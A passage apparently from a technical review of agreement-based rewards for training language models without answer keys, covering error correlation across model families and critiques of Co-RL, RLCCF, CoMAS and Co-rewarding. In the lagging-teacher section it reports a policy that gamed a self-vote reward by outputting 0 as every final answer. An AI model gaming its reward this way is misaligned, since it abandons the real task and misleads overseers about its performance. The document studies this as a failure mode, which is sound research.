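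The second copy's advantage is partly illusory, though. Its weights are identical to the policy's, so it only corrects problems that the policy already sometimes solves, and a vote over many rollouts would capture most of that gain. The second copy's most common answer to each problem is also the same as the policy's.

Sampling luck also makes the models look more independent than they are. A copy has a kappa of 0.58 with Qwen2.5-7B instead of 1 because each answer is a single random draw. If $r_{AB}$ is the error correlation between two models, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are their correlations with their own copies, the correlation between their underlying accuracies from question to question is

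$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this is about $0.44/\sqrt{0.58\times0.51}$, or 0.8. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, it is about 0.95. Both figures are rough because they come from only 500 problems, but they suggest that mostly the same problems are hard even for models from different families. When each reference's answer is a majority vote over many rollouts, the correlation between errors will be closer to these figures than to the single-answer ones, so comparing the models' majority votes directly would be better.

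Finding the same problems hard is less harmful than making the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates the two in an experiment with the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which language models had to judge what a teammate was thinking. A statistical model based only on how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each language model was predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would be expected if errors were independent. Copies of one model failed together even more often than that. Mixing different models removed this excess, but not the joint errors due to shared difficulty. Kappa doesn't distinguish shared difficulty from shared mistakes, so it can be high even when the errors are harmless because the models' wrong answers differ.

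In a large pool, a high perfect-selector score is also weak evidence of useful knowledge, especially on multiple-choice questions. At least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

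### Agreement when both models are wrong

Another way to isolate shared mistakes is to measure how often two models' answers match on the questions both get wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, did this for 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Every pair matched more often than if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, by at least 2.97 standard deviations and typically by about 13. Some of the matches came from flaws in the test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong, and six of those questions had a mistaken key or several correct options.

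Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the same idea on a larger scale. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They did the same for 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 12.7% for random choice, and 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33.3%.

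They then used regression to estimate how agreement on errors varies with the characteristics of the pair:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement of an average pair from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

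On HELM, a moderate rise in both models' accuracy is associated with about six times as much extra agreement as a shared developer is. On Hugging Face, models that share both a developer and an architecture agree about 14 points more than models that share neither. A wider gap in size is associated with slightly less agreement. The Hugging Face figures may understate the effect of different ancestry because the leaderboard includes many models that individuals fine-tuned from large developers' base models, and two of these can count as coming from different developers while sharing a base.

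Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated strongly, at about 0.65 for an average pair from different developers. More accurate models again made more similar errors. Pairs from the same developer had a slightly higher correlation, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

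These multiple-choice numbers don't carry over to agreement rewards on mathematics. In the MATH test, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B were both wrong on 185 problems and gave the same answer on 12 of them, or 6%. Even Qwen2.5-7B and its own copy matched on only 20% of the problems both got wrong. The rates differ mainly because a free-form problem has more possible wrong answers. The Hugging Face data also use each model's top-ranked option, with no random sampling. With the same models, training on multiple-choice questions should produce many more harmful labels than training on problems with numerical answers.

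### Similarity adjusted for chance

Kappa ignores which wrong answers the models give, and agreement on errors ignores how often both models are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers both. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, has the same form as kappa, but it counts matching answers instead of matching success:

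$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{obs}}=\operatorname{mean}_x\sum_{i}p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

$p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o_i$ of question $x$, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they would match if each picked an option at random with those probabilities. The chance term imagines independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With $\bar p_j$ for the average probability that model $j$ gives to the correct option, and $k$ for the number of options,

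$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\operatorname{mean}_x\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and are both right on 50% of the questions and both wrong on 30%. Their kappa is 0.58 whatever wrong answers they give. CAPA is 0.66 if they always choose the same option when both are wrong, and 0.15 if they never do.

The probabilities matter when models are unsure. Suppose one model gives the two options in a question probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, although their probabilities are almost identical. In a second pair, one model gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 51% and 49%, so their top answers match but their confidence is very different. CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second.

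Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to prevent it.

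This agrees with the regressions of Kim and colleagues, and together the two results suggest that it is hard to get competence and independence from the same reference. Stronger references can still reduce the total number of harmful labels. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 35% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 75% of those. Wrong agreement, which produces the harmful labels, drops from 21% of all questions to 7.5%. But adding more strong references does less to remove the harmful labels that are left, because the strong models' errors are more alike.

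There is some evidence that CAPA predicts what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on the labels of smaller ones, for 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two started out less similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, and it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap. The result supports measuring similarity before a run, but because the training was supervised on fixed labels, it doesn't show how large the effect would be for an agreement reward.

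CAPA has a weakness for this purpose, because agreement on correct answers also raises it. In the example above, the pair that never shares a wrong answer still scores 0.15, because the two models are right together more often than independent ones would be. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object to this and count only matches on wrong answers, as a share of the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong. They also estimate chance agreement separately for each question, from the wrong answers of other models. When nearly every model picks the same tempting wrong option, this correction avoids treating the match as a special similarity between two of them. But an agreement reward still reinforces those shared errors, so raw wrong agreement is a better guide to the damage a given reference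 would do.

### Different names, similar errors

Choosing models from different families does not guarantee that they err independently. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found that errors correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Together, the 17 models carried about as much information as 2.86 independent voters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on 500 everyday calculation problems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built them.

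*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors were not detectably more alike between small models from the same family than between models from different families. It tested the models on Fermi estimation, which means guessing the rough size of an unfamiliar quantity. Errors correlated across models at 0.40 to 0.69, depending on the question set, even after a common trend with the size of the quantity was removed. Estimation depends heavily on remembered facts, so common training text may matter more than family on this task.

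Developers train their models on much of the same web data, so gaps in that data can mislead all of the models. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to parts of Rust software packages that don't exist. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other invented items. This is probably because incomplete pretraining data leave different models with the same confusions about modules, while the other errors depend more on context. Models could also give the same wrong answer to mathematics problems that have a common misreading, though the low rate of agreement on wrong answers in the MATH test suggests that most problems don't have this effect.

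*Distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct link between families. DeepSeek, for example, trained its Qwen-based and Llama-based distilled models on the outputs of its own R1 model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found a high degree of distillation in most of the models it tested, except Claude, Doubao and Gemini. This is a reason to test two models from different developers before assuming that their errors are unrelated, though it doesn't show how often the tested models share wrong answers.

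Models can share ancestry that isn't publicly known. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. For comparison, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and Llama 3.1 70B, which are openly related, did so on 97%.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this kind of overlap to test whether two models share ancestry. Li asks models for obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened, and counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. Models can't work out such facts by reasoning, and a wrong guess could be almost any plausible year, so repeated matches suggest that the models inherited the same errors. Pairs that share a base match at a rate of at least 0.30, and independently retrained models at less than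 0.10.

By this test, a family name can also overstate how closely models are related. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 appear closely related, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 look like separately trained models, as do Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The test compares wrong answers, and some models give few because they refuse most questions they can't answer. It also measures shared memory of facts, so a designer would still need to check how often models agree on wrong answers to the kind of question used in training. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) reports a similar mixture in the responses of 32 models to 10,000 prompts. Families formed clear clusters, but the distances between them shrank over time.

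### What agreement shows without an answer key

Without labels, a designer can directly observe only raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. This includes questions that both get right and questions on which they share a wrong answer. The MATH test figures show how misleading raw agreement can be. The last column applies Goel and colleagues' chance correction, using only the models' overall accuracies and treating accidental matches between wrong answers as negligible.

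| Partner of Qwen2.5-3B | Raw agreement | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second copy | 45.0% | 40.6% | 4.4% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 43.2% | 39.0% | 4.2% | 0.23 |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 35.4% | 31.0% | 4.4% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.2% | 31.8% | 2.4% | 0.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 28.2% | 24.2% | 4.0% | 0.16 |

A designer who chose the partner with the lowest raw agreement with Qwen2.5-3B would pick Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Phi disagrees with Qwen mainly because it is right on only about 28% of the problems, compared with about 43% for Llama-3.2-3B. It also shares more of Qwen's mistakes than Llama does. Raw agreement and agreement on errors also differ in Kim and colleagues' regressions on HELM, where accuracy and a shared developer explain 87% of the variation between pairs in raw agreement but only 61% in agreement on errors.

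The chance correction removes most of this distortion. It needs no labels for individual questions, so a designer could take the accuracies from a similar benchmark that has an answer key. After the correction, Llama and Phi score almost the same. The corrected score can't show that Llama is the better partner, because it still doesn't separate shared right answers from shared wrong ones.

Tieman and Markou offer a label-free measure that doesn't compare answers. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' responses together. Large savings mean that the texts share patterns. They subtracted the savings that shuffled versions of the same texts would also give, then compared the result with shared errors on ten separate benchmarks. Models whose texts had less in common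 shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after controls for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure could help narrow a long list of candidates but is too weak to choose between two. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether pools of models with dissimilar texts perform better.

A small labelled sample is more informative than any of these substitutes. With 500 problems, the standard error of complementarity is about 2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 31% from 22%. Wrong agreement is rarer and needs a larger sample. At a true rate of 4%, the standard error is about 0.9 points with 500 problems and 0.4 points with 2,000. The sample should come from questions like those in the training set. The designer should repeat the test during co-training, because the models' votes can grow more alike as they learn from each other.

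## References from different model families

Models from different families share fewer mistakes before training, but that doesn't show how much a reference from a different family helps. The most direct evidence comes from Co-RL, in which Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of models on levels 3 to 5 of the MATH dataset. The smaller pair consisted of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B, and the larger pair of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model sampled 12 rollouts per question and went through the questions twice.

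They scored the models on seven benchmarks. Three test mathematics (GSM8K's school-level word problems, MATH-500 and AMC), three test coding (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench), and GPQA tests graduate-level science. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the true answers and with four label-free rewards that need no second model. Of these four, TTRL uses a self-vote reward, Intuitor and RENT reward confident predictions, and Co-rewarding-II takes its labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

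Averaged over the four models, the self-vote scored 47.9%. Yang and colleagues then added variety in three steps: a second copy of the policy as the reference, a reference from a different family, and a different family plus rephrased questions for one of the two models. The last step reached 49.8%. The three steps together added 1.9 points, or about 0.6 per step, and the change of family was only one of them.

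The headline gains are larger because they compare Co-RL with the untrained models. They range from 3.0 to 7.9 points in the current version of the paper and from 3.0 to 8.6 in the first version. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the reference. In the first version, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 39.0% on HumanEval to at least 59% with every reward, although the training questions were all mathematical. Yang and colleagues used a chat template to test the trained models but not the untrained base models, which may explain part of the jump. HumanEval alone accounts for almost half of this model's average gain with a different-family reference.

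### Which partner gains

The first version gives results for each step on the two 3B models. The mathematics columns average GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-3B, all seven | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, all seven | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 40.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 | 45.2 |
| True answers | 47.4 | 59.0 | 43.0 | 52.6 |
| Self-vote | 47.3 | 59.4 | 43.1 | 51.5 |
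| Second copy | 48.7 | 60.6 | 42.7 | 52.4 |
| Different family | 48.5 | 60.2 | 43.7 | 54.8 |
| Different family, rephrased questions | 49.3 | 61.2 | 43.9 | 54.6 |

Replacing the second copy with a model from the other family raised Llama's mathematics score by 2.4 points and lowered Qwen's by 0.4. The swap changed the reference's competence as well as its independence, since Qwen scored 56.6% on MATH-500 before training and Llama 43.8%. Llama therefore got a more accurate reference and Qwen a less accurate one, and better labels alone could explain Llama's gain.

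Qwen's result is better evidence for independence. Its mathematics score hardly fell, even though its new reference started about 13 points lower on MATH-500. We would expect this if Llama's wrong votes rarely match Qwen's wrong rollouts, and so waste questions without reinforcing mistakes. A cleaner test would compare the second copy with an equally accurate reference from another family, but Yang and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

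The vision-language results show a similar asymmetry. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-VL-3B with InternVL3.5-2B, which has a different language model and image encoder, and trained the pair on two sets of illustrated mathematics problems in separate runs. Before training, InternVL was stronger, averaging 43.1% over four benchmarks against Qwen's 37.2%.

| Training set | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gain over self-vote | InternVL3.5-2B, gain over self-vote |
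| --- | --- | --- |
| open-r1 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| MMR1 | +3.2 | −0.2 |

The weaker partner again gained more, and the stronger one did about as well as it would have with its own vote. These runs have no second-copy control, so they can't show whether the other model's family mattered or only its accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also trained three models together, adding Qwen3-1.7B to the 3B pair. Compared with the self-vote, Llama gained 1.6 points and Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.2, while Qwen3-1.7B gained nothing. Each model in the ring takes its labels from one peer, so the third model doesn't enlarge any vote. Whatever the order of the ring, one of the two Qwen models takes its labels from the other, so the run mixes references from the same family and from different ones. The current version adds runs with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-Instruct or IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct as the third model. All five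 models in these runs improved, and each matched or beat the same model trained on true answers.

### A pool from four developers

RLCCF, by Yuan and colleagues, pools more families at once, combining Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-9B, Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM3-8B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training made three passes over 700 MATH problems, 100 from each of the dataset's seven subjects. To keep the comparison fair, each self-voting model cast 64 votes on its own label, the same number as the whole pool, and every model updated on 16 rollouts.

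The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | Untrained | Self-vote | Pooled vote | Gain over self-vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 40.60 | +0.29 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.80 | +0.15 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 38.48 | +1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.51 | +1.51 |
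| Majority vote of all four | 48.70 | 48.06 | 50.90 | +2.84 |

The two models that did best with self-votes gained almost nothing from the pool, and the other two gained about 1.5 points each. Qwen and InternLM made even their small gains only when votes were weighted by self-consistency, and with a plain count both finished slightly below their self-vote scores. So, at least in a run of this length, the stronger models got little from three other families that they couldn't get from more of their own rollouts.

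Accurate references don't guarantee that a policy will learn quickly from them. The group's vote was already right on 81% of MATH-500 before training, but Llama's own accuracy there rose only from 49% to 50%.

Self-vote training improved all four models individually but lowered their joint majority vote from 48.7% to 48.1%. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the self-trained models became more consistent but settled on different answers, and their majority vote was wrong. Pooled training raised the joint vote to 50.9%. Most of that rise came from OlympiadBench and AMC, where the vote improved by 4.2 and 3.6 points. On AIME, it stayed at 6 correct answers out of 30.

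RLCCF has no control pool of four Qwen models or four copies of one model. The comparison therefore shows that a pool from four families beats a self-vote by a small margin, but not how much of that margin comes from using different families.

### How much of this could be chance

The benchmarks differ in size, but each counts equally in the averages. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, MATH-500 has 500, GPQA's Diamond subset has 198, HumanEval has 164 and AMC has 83. One AMC problem is worth 1.2 points on AMC and 0.17 points on a seven-benchmark average. Training Qwen2.5-3B with a second copy beat its self-vote by 1.4 points on that average, and five AMC problems account for 0.9 of those points.

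Yang and colleagues say they averaged eight answers per AMC problem over three evaluation seeds. But in the first version, the 3B models' AMC scores all equal a whole number of problems out of 83, as they would with one answer per problem. The other benchmarks use one answer per problem.

With one answer per question, the difference between two rewards on one model has a standard error of roughly 1 point over the seven benchmarks. Averaging over four models reduces it to roughly half a point. The full range of 1.9 points is thus probably more than luck in the test questions, but a typical step of 0.6 points within it is not clearly distinguishable from zero. The largest headline gain was revised from 8.6 to 7.9 points, a change about the size of one step.

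Yuan and colleagues reduce part of this noise by sampling 32 answers per problem, but more answers don't make up for having few problems. AIME has only 30 problems, and it accounts for a third of Llama's 1.5-point gain.

Neither group reports how much its results vary between training runs with different random seeds. This matters especially for the self-vote baseline, because in Yang and colleagues' experiments the self-vote run of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined steadily. A single unlucky baseline run could account for much of a two-point difference between conditions when results are averaged over four models. A reliable estimate of the effect of family would require at least three runs each of the second-copy and different-family conditions.

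### Why true answers came out behind

In the 3B table, training with a reference from a different family beats training on true answers by 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.7 points for Llama. Label accuracy can't explain the difference, because a majority vote can't be more accurate than the correct answer.

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.2% after training on true answers and 80.4% after self-voting. Chance doesn't explain this gap of about 55 problems, so something about the true-answer run probably lowered its score.

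One plausible cause is the speed of learning. On a hard question, few or none of the 12 rollouts match the true answer, so the policy often gets no update. The most common answer always matches some rollouts, and rewarding it makes the policy more consistent quickly. This raises single-answer accuracy, which most of these benchmarks measure, wherever the policy's most common answer is already right. In the long training run by He and colleagues, the self-vote also matched or beat true answers early on, before it collapsed. Two passes through MATH may end before the advantage of correct labels appears.

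The settings may also favour the label-free methods. Yang and colleagues took their learning rate and batch size from Co-rewarding, a label-free method, and don't describe tuning them separately for true answers. The result supports the claim that agreement rewards can match true answers in short runs with these settings, but it gives no reason to prefer a vote when an answer key is available.

### The budget-matched comparison

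Co-RL trains two models while the self-vote trains one, so Yang and colleagues added a comparison with equal budgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately, each on its own votes, then pooled four answers from each model into one eight-answer vote at test time. They pooled answers from the two Co-RL models in the same way.

| Models that vote at test time | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
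| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-vote training, Qwen | 88.2 | 68.8 | 39.8 | 65.6 |
| Self-vote training, Llama | 65.7 | 56.0 | 27.7 | 49.8 |
| Self-vote training, both | 88.2 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 64.9 |
| Co-RL, Qwen | 87.4 | 72.8 | 37.4 | 65.9 |
| Co-RL, Llama | 87.3 | 58.8 | 33.7 | 59.9 |
| Co-RL, both | 90.1 | 70.8 | 39.8 | 66.9 |

The 65.7% for the self-trained Llama on GSM8K with voting looks wrong. In the main results, the same combination of model and reward scored 77.9% with a single answer per problem. Voting should help, and it raised the other three trained models' GSM8K scores by about 7 to 8 points. It also raised the self-trained Llama's score on MATH-500 by 5.8 points. A 12-point loss on GSM8K alone is more likely to be a fault in the evaluation than an effect of training.

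If voting had added 7 points here too, the score would be about 85% and Llama's average about 56%. Co-RL's advantage for Llama would shrink from 10 points to about 4. It is unclear whether the same fault affected the combined vote of the two self-trained models. Outside GSM8K, Co-RL's lead in the combined vote is 14 problems on MATH-500 and one on AMC.

Even without the suspicious number, the comparison supports the conclusion that combining self-trained models can work worse than using the better one alone. Adding the self-trained Llama to the self-trained Qwen lowered the score on both MATH-500 and AMC. In the vision-language version, the combined vote of the self-trained models also scored below the better model on both training sets, while after Co-RL it beat both models each time. Training on each other's labels improves the weaker model most, so the weaker model lowers the vote's score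 less. This agrees with the rise in RLCCF's group vote.

Even with equal budgets, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the two models in the matched baseline never label each other. Isolating that effect would require a baseline in which two copies of the same model label each other.

### When other models judge instead of vote

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a second training experiment with a same-family control, although its reward comes from judgments instead of matching answers. Models discuss questions in mathematics, coding and science, taking turns to propose a solution, criticize it, and score it from 1 to 3 in light of the criticism. A high score rewards the solution and a low score rewards the criticism. The system picks a model at random for each turn, so a model can judge its own work.

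They compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a pair made up of one Qwen copy and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives average gains over untrained Qwen on seven benchmarks for four ways of using the models at test time. It also includes their main run with four Qwen copies.

| Use at test time | Two Qwens | Four Qwens | Qwen and Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direct answer | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
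| Vote over several answers | +0.9 | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| Debate | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| AutoGen, a scripted conversation | +9.7 | +9.8 | +6.6 |

In the first three rows, adding one Llama to a Qwen helped more than adding one or three more Qwens. The comparison is with untrained Qwen throughout, so a stronger reference probably doesn't explain this, and it is some of the best evidence that variety itself helps. Xue and colleagues write that the mixed pair was consistently better, but under AutoGen it was 3 points worse. The AutoGen scores are hard to interpret because the untrained model gets 84.0% on GSM8K when it answers directly and only 52.6% under AutoGen. Much of the gain in that row may come from learning to handle the format.

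The evidence has the same limits as before. HumanEval's 164 problems account for almost half of the mixed pair's advantage on direct answers. Xue and colleagues repeated evaluations only for the four-copy run, using five random seeds, and didn't repeat the training.

Yang and colleagues report that Co-RL beats CoMAS by 4.0 points on average, using two models instead of four. This comparison also provides little evidence about families. They copied the older methods' scores from Xue and colleagues and trained only their own method. On MATH-500, Co-RL leads the copied self-vote score by 11.8 points, but the lead is only 0.4 points in their own runs on the closely related Qwen2.5-3B base model. Differences in training settings probably explain most of the larger gap. Yang and colleagues also changed how coding answers are chosen, because the original procedure could credit a response that quotes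 several candidate programs if any one of them passes.

A larger study of judging involves no training at all. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and as verifiers, which read a solution and call it correct or incorrect. Their nine tasks include mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They define *verifier gain* as

$$\text{gain}=\text{precision}-\text{solver accuracy}$$

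Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution, its accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, so the gain (precision minus the solver's original accuracy) is the most this filtering can add.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, its precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver's accuracy. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, its precision is 63% and the gain is 3 points.

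Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when a model verified its own solutions, somewhat larger when it verified those of other models in its family, and largest when it verified solutions from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families. Gains also fell as the solver's and verifier's solutions became more alike.

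Two features of the design make the size of the family effect uncertain. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so some of their cross-family pairs share a developer, which probably understates the benefit of using an unrelated family. The design may also overstate the benefit, because Qwen3 models were among the best solvers and usually verified weaker solvers when paired with other families. Weaker solvers have more room for improvement, which could explain part of the larger gain.

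CoMAS gives a rough idea of how small the gain can be when copies of a model judge each other. At the start of training, 39.5% of the solutions its rewards favoured were correct, while the model's accuracy on validation questions was 38.4%. After 30 steps, the figures were 50.1% and 45.8%. The two measurements use different questions, but they suggest that the solutions favoured by the judgments were correct only about 1 to 4 percentage points more often than the solver's solutions overall.

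These results don't transfer directly to agreement rewards. A judge may recognize a correct solution to a problem it couldn't solve, but a voting reference can reward a correct answer only if it finds that answer itself. However, a voting reference rewards a wrong answer only if it gives the same wrong answer, while a judge can accept any wrong solution that looks convincing. A second model of the same family is therefore likely to do less harm as a voter than as a judge on problems with many possible answers.

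## References that are checkpoints of the same base model

A reference from another family makes different mistakes from the policy, but it has to be competent and takes up memory. Models related to the policy are easier to get. The table lists them from most to least closely related.

| Reference | What it shares with the policy | Extra memory | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy with another sampling seed | All current weights | None | More rollouts |
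| A slowly updated copy | An average of past weights | One copy of the weights | A second set of rollouts at every step |
| An earlier checkpoint | Weights from an earlier step | One copy while it votes, plus disk space | One pass over the questions |
| A separately trained copy | The starting weights | Weights, gradients and optimizer | A second training run |
| A version fine-tuned on other data | The pretraining | One copy if frozen | One pass if frozen |

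Storing a model with 7 billion parameters for sampling takes about 14 GB of memory, at two bytes per parameter. Training it with the common AdamW optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB. A co-trained copy therefore needs roughly eight times as much memory as a copy used only for voting.

### The same weights, sampled again

A new sampling seed changes only the luck of the draw, so with enough rollouts both copies vote for the same answer.

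*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called Co-rewarding-I, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each training question with a new setting and the same answer. The policy answers both versions, and the majority vote on each version labels the rollouts on the other. Compared with a control trained on both versions with ordinary self-votes, swapping the labels raised the average over four mathematics benchmarks by less than a point for both Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, the English part of the DAPO questions. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but a policy that has the mathematics wrong will probably get both versions wrong.

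### A teacher that lags behind the policy

Co-rewarding-II, from the same paper, takes the labels from a slowly changing copy of the policy, called the teacher. Each training step $k$ goes as follows:

1. The policy, with weights $\theta_k$, samples eight rollouts for each question.
2. The trainer moves the teacher's weights $\tilde\theta$ slightly toward the policy's: $\tilde\theta_k=\alpha_k\tilde\theta_{k-1}+(1-\alpha_k)\theta_k$.
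3. The teacher samples eight rollouts of its own, and their most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO updates the policy with rewards for matching this label. The teacher changes only through the averaging in step 2.

This kind of average is an exponential moving average, because the influence of each past policy decays exponentially. The weight $\alpha_k$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve over the $K$ steps of the run:

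$$\alpha_k=\alpha_{\text{end}}-\frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

The published formula has 1 in place of the first $\alpha_{\text{end}}$, so its value goes from 0.9901 to 1 and doesn't match the stated endpoints. The difference hardly matters in runs of this length.

The teacher changes very little under this schedule. Zhang and colleagues trained for about 200 steps on MATH. At the end of such a run, the untrained model still makes up about 36% of the teacher's weights, while the policies from the second half of the run together make up about 17%. In a run of 320 steps, which is typical for DAPO-14k, the untrained model's share is about 20%.

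Co-rewarding-II uses one network as both the teacher and the reference policy for GRPO's drift penalty. A run that already has this penalty therefore needs extra rollouts but no extra model in memory. A run without the penalty also has to load the teacher into memory.

The lag protects against mistakes that the policy picks up during training. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained on self-votes correctly worked out the answer, 142, but gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned that giving the same final answer every time earns the reward. When Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed this way, its MATH-500 score fell from 73.4% to 2.8%, but its score on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, barely moved (53.0% to 52.8%). With self-votes, zeros earn full reward as soon as they are the majority. A lagging teacher's majority answer is still 142, so the zeros earn nothing. The habit can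 spread to the teacher only if it lasts for many steps, because no single step contributes more than 1% of the teacher's weights.

Lag can't remove mistakes that were there from the start. Before the first update, the teacher and the policy are the same model. If the policy's most common answer to a question is 7 and the correct answer is 5, the teacher's vote is also 7. Training then makes 7 more common in the policy, and the averaging passes this on to the teacher. The teacher's vote can change only if training on other questions improves the policy's answer to this one.

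The protection may also weaken in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues' longest runs lasted about 330 steps. If the same schedule were stretched over 2,000 steps, the teacher would retain almost nothing of the untrained model, and early in the run it would trail the policy by only about 100 steps.

### What the lagging teacher gains

Zhang and colleagues also tested a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher. The table gives averages over MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024.

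| Policy and training set | Self-vote | Frozen copy | Moving teacher | True answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
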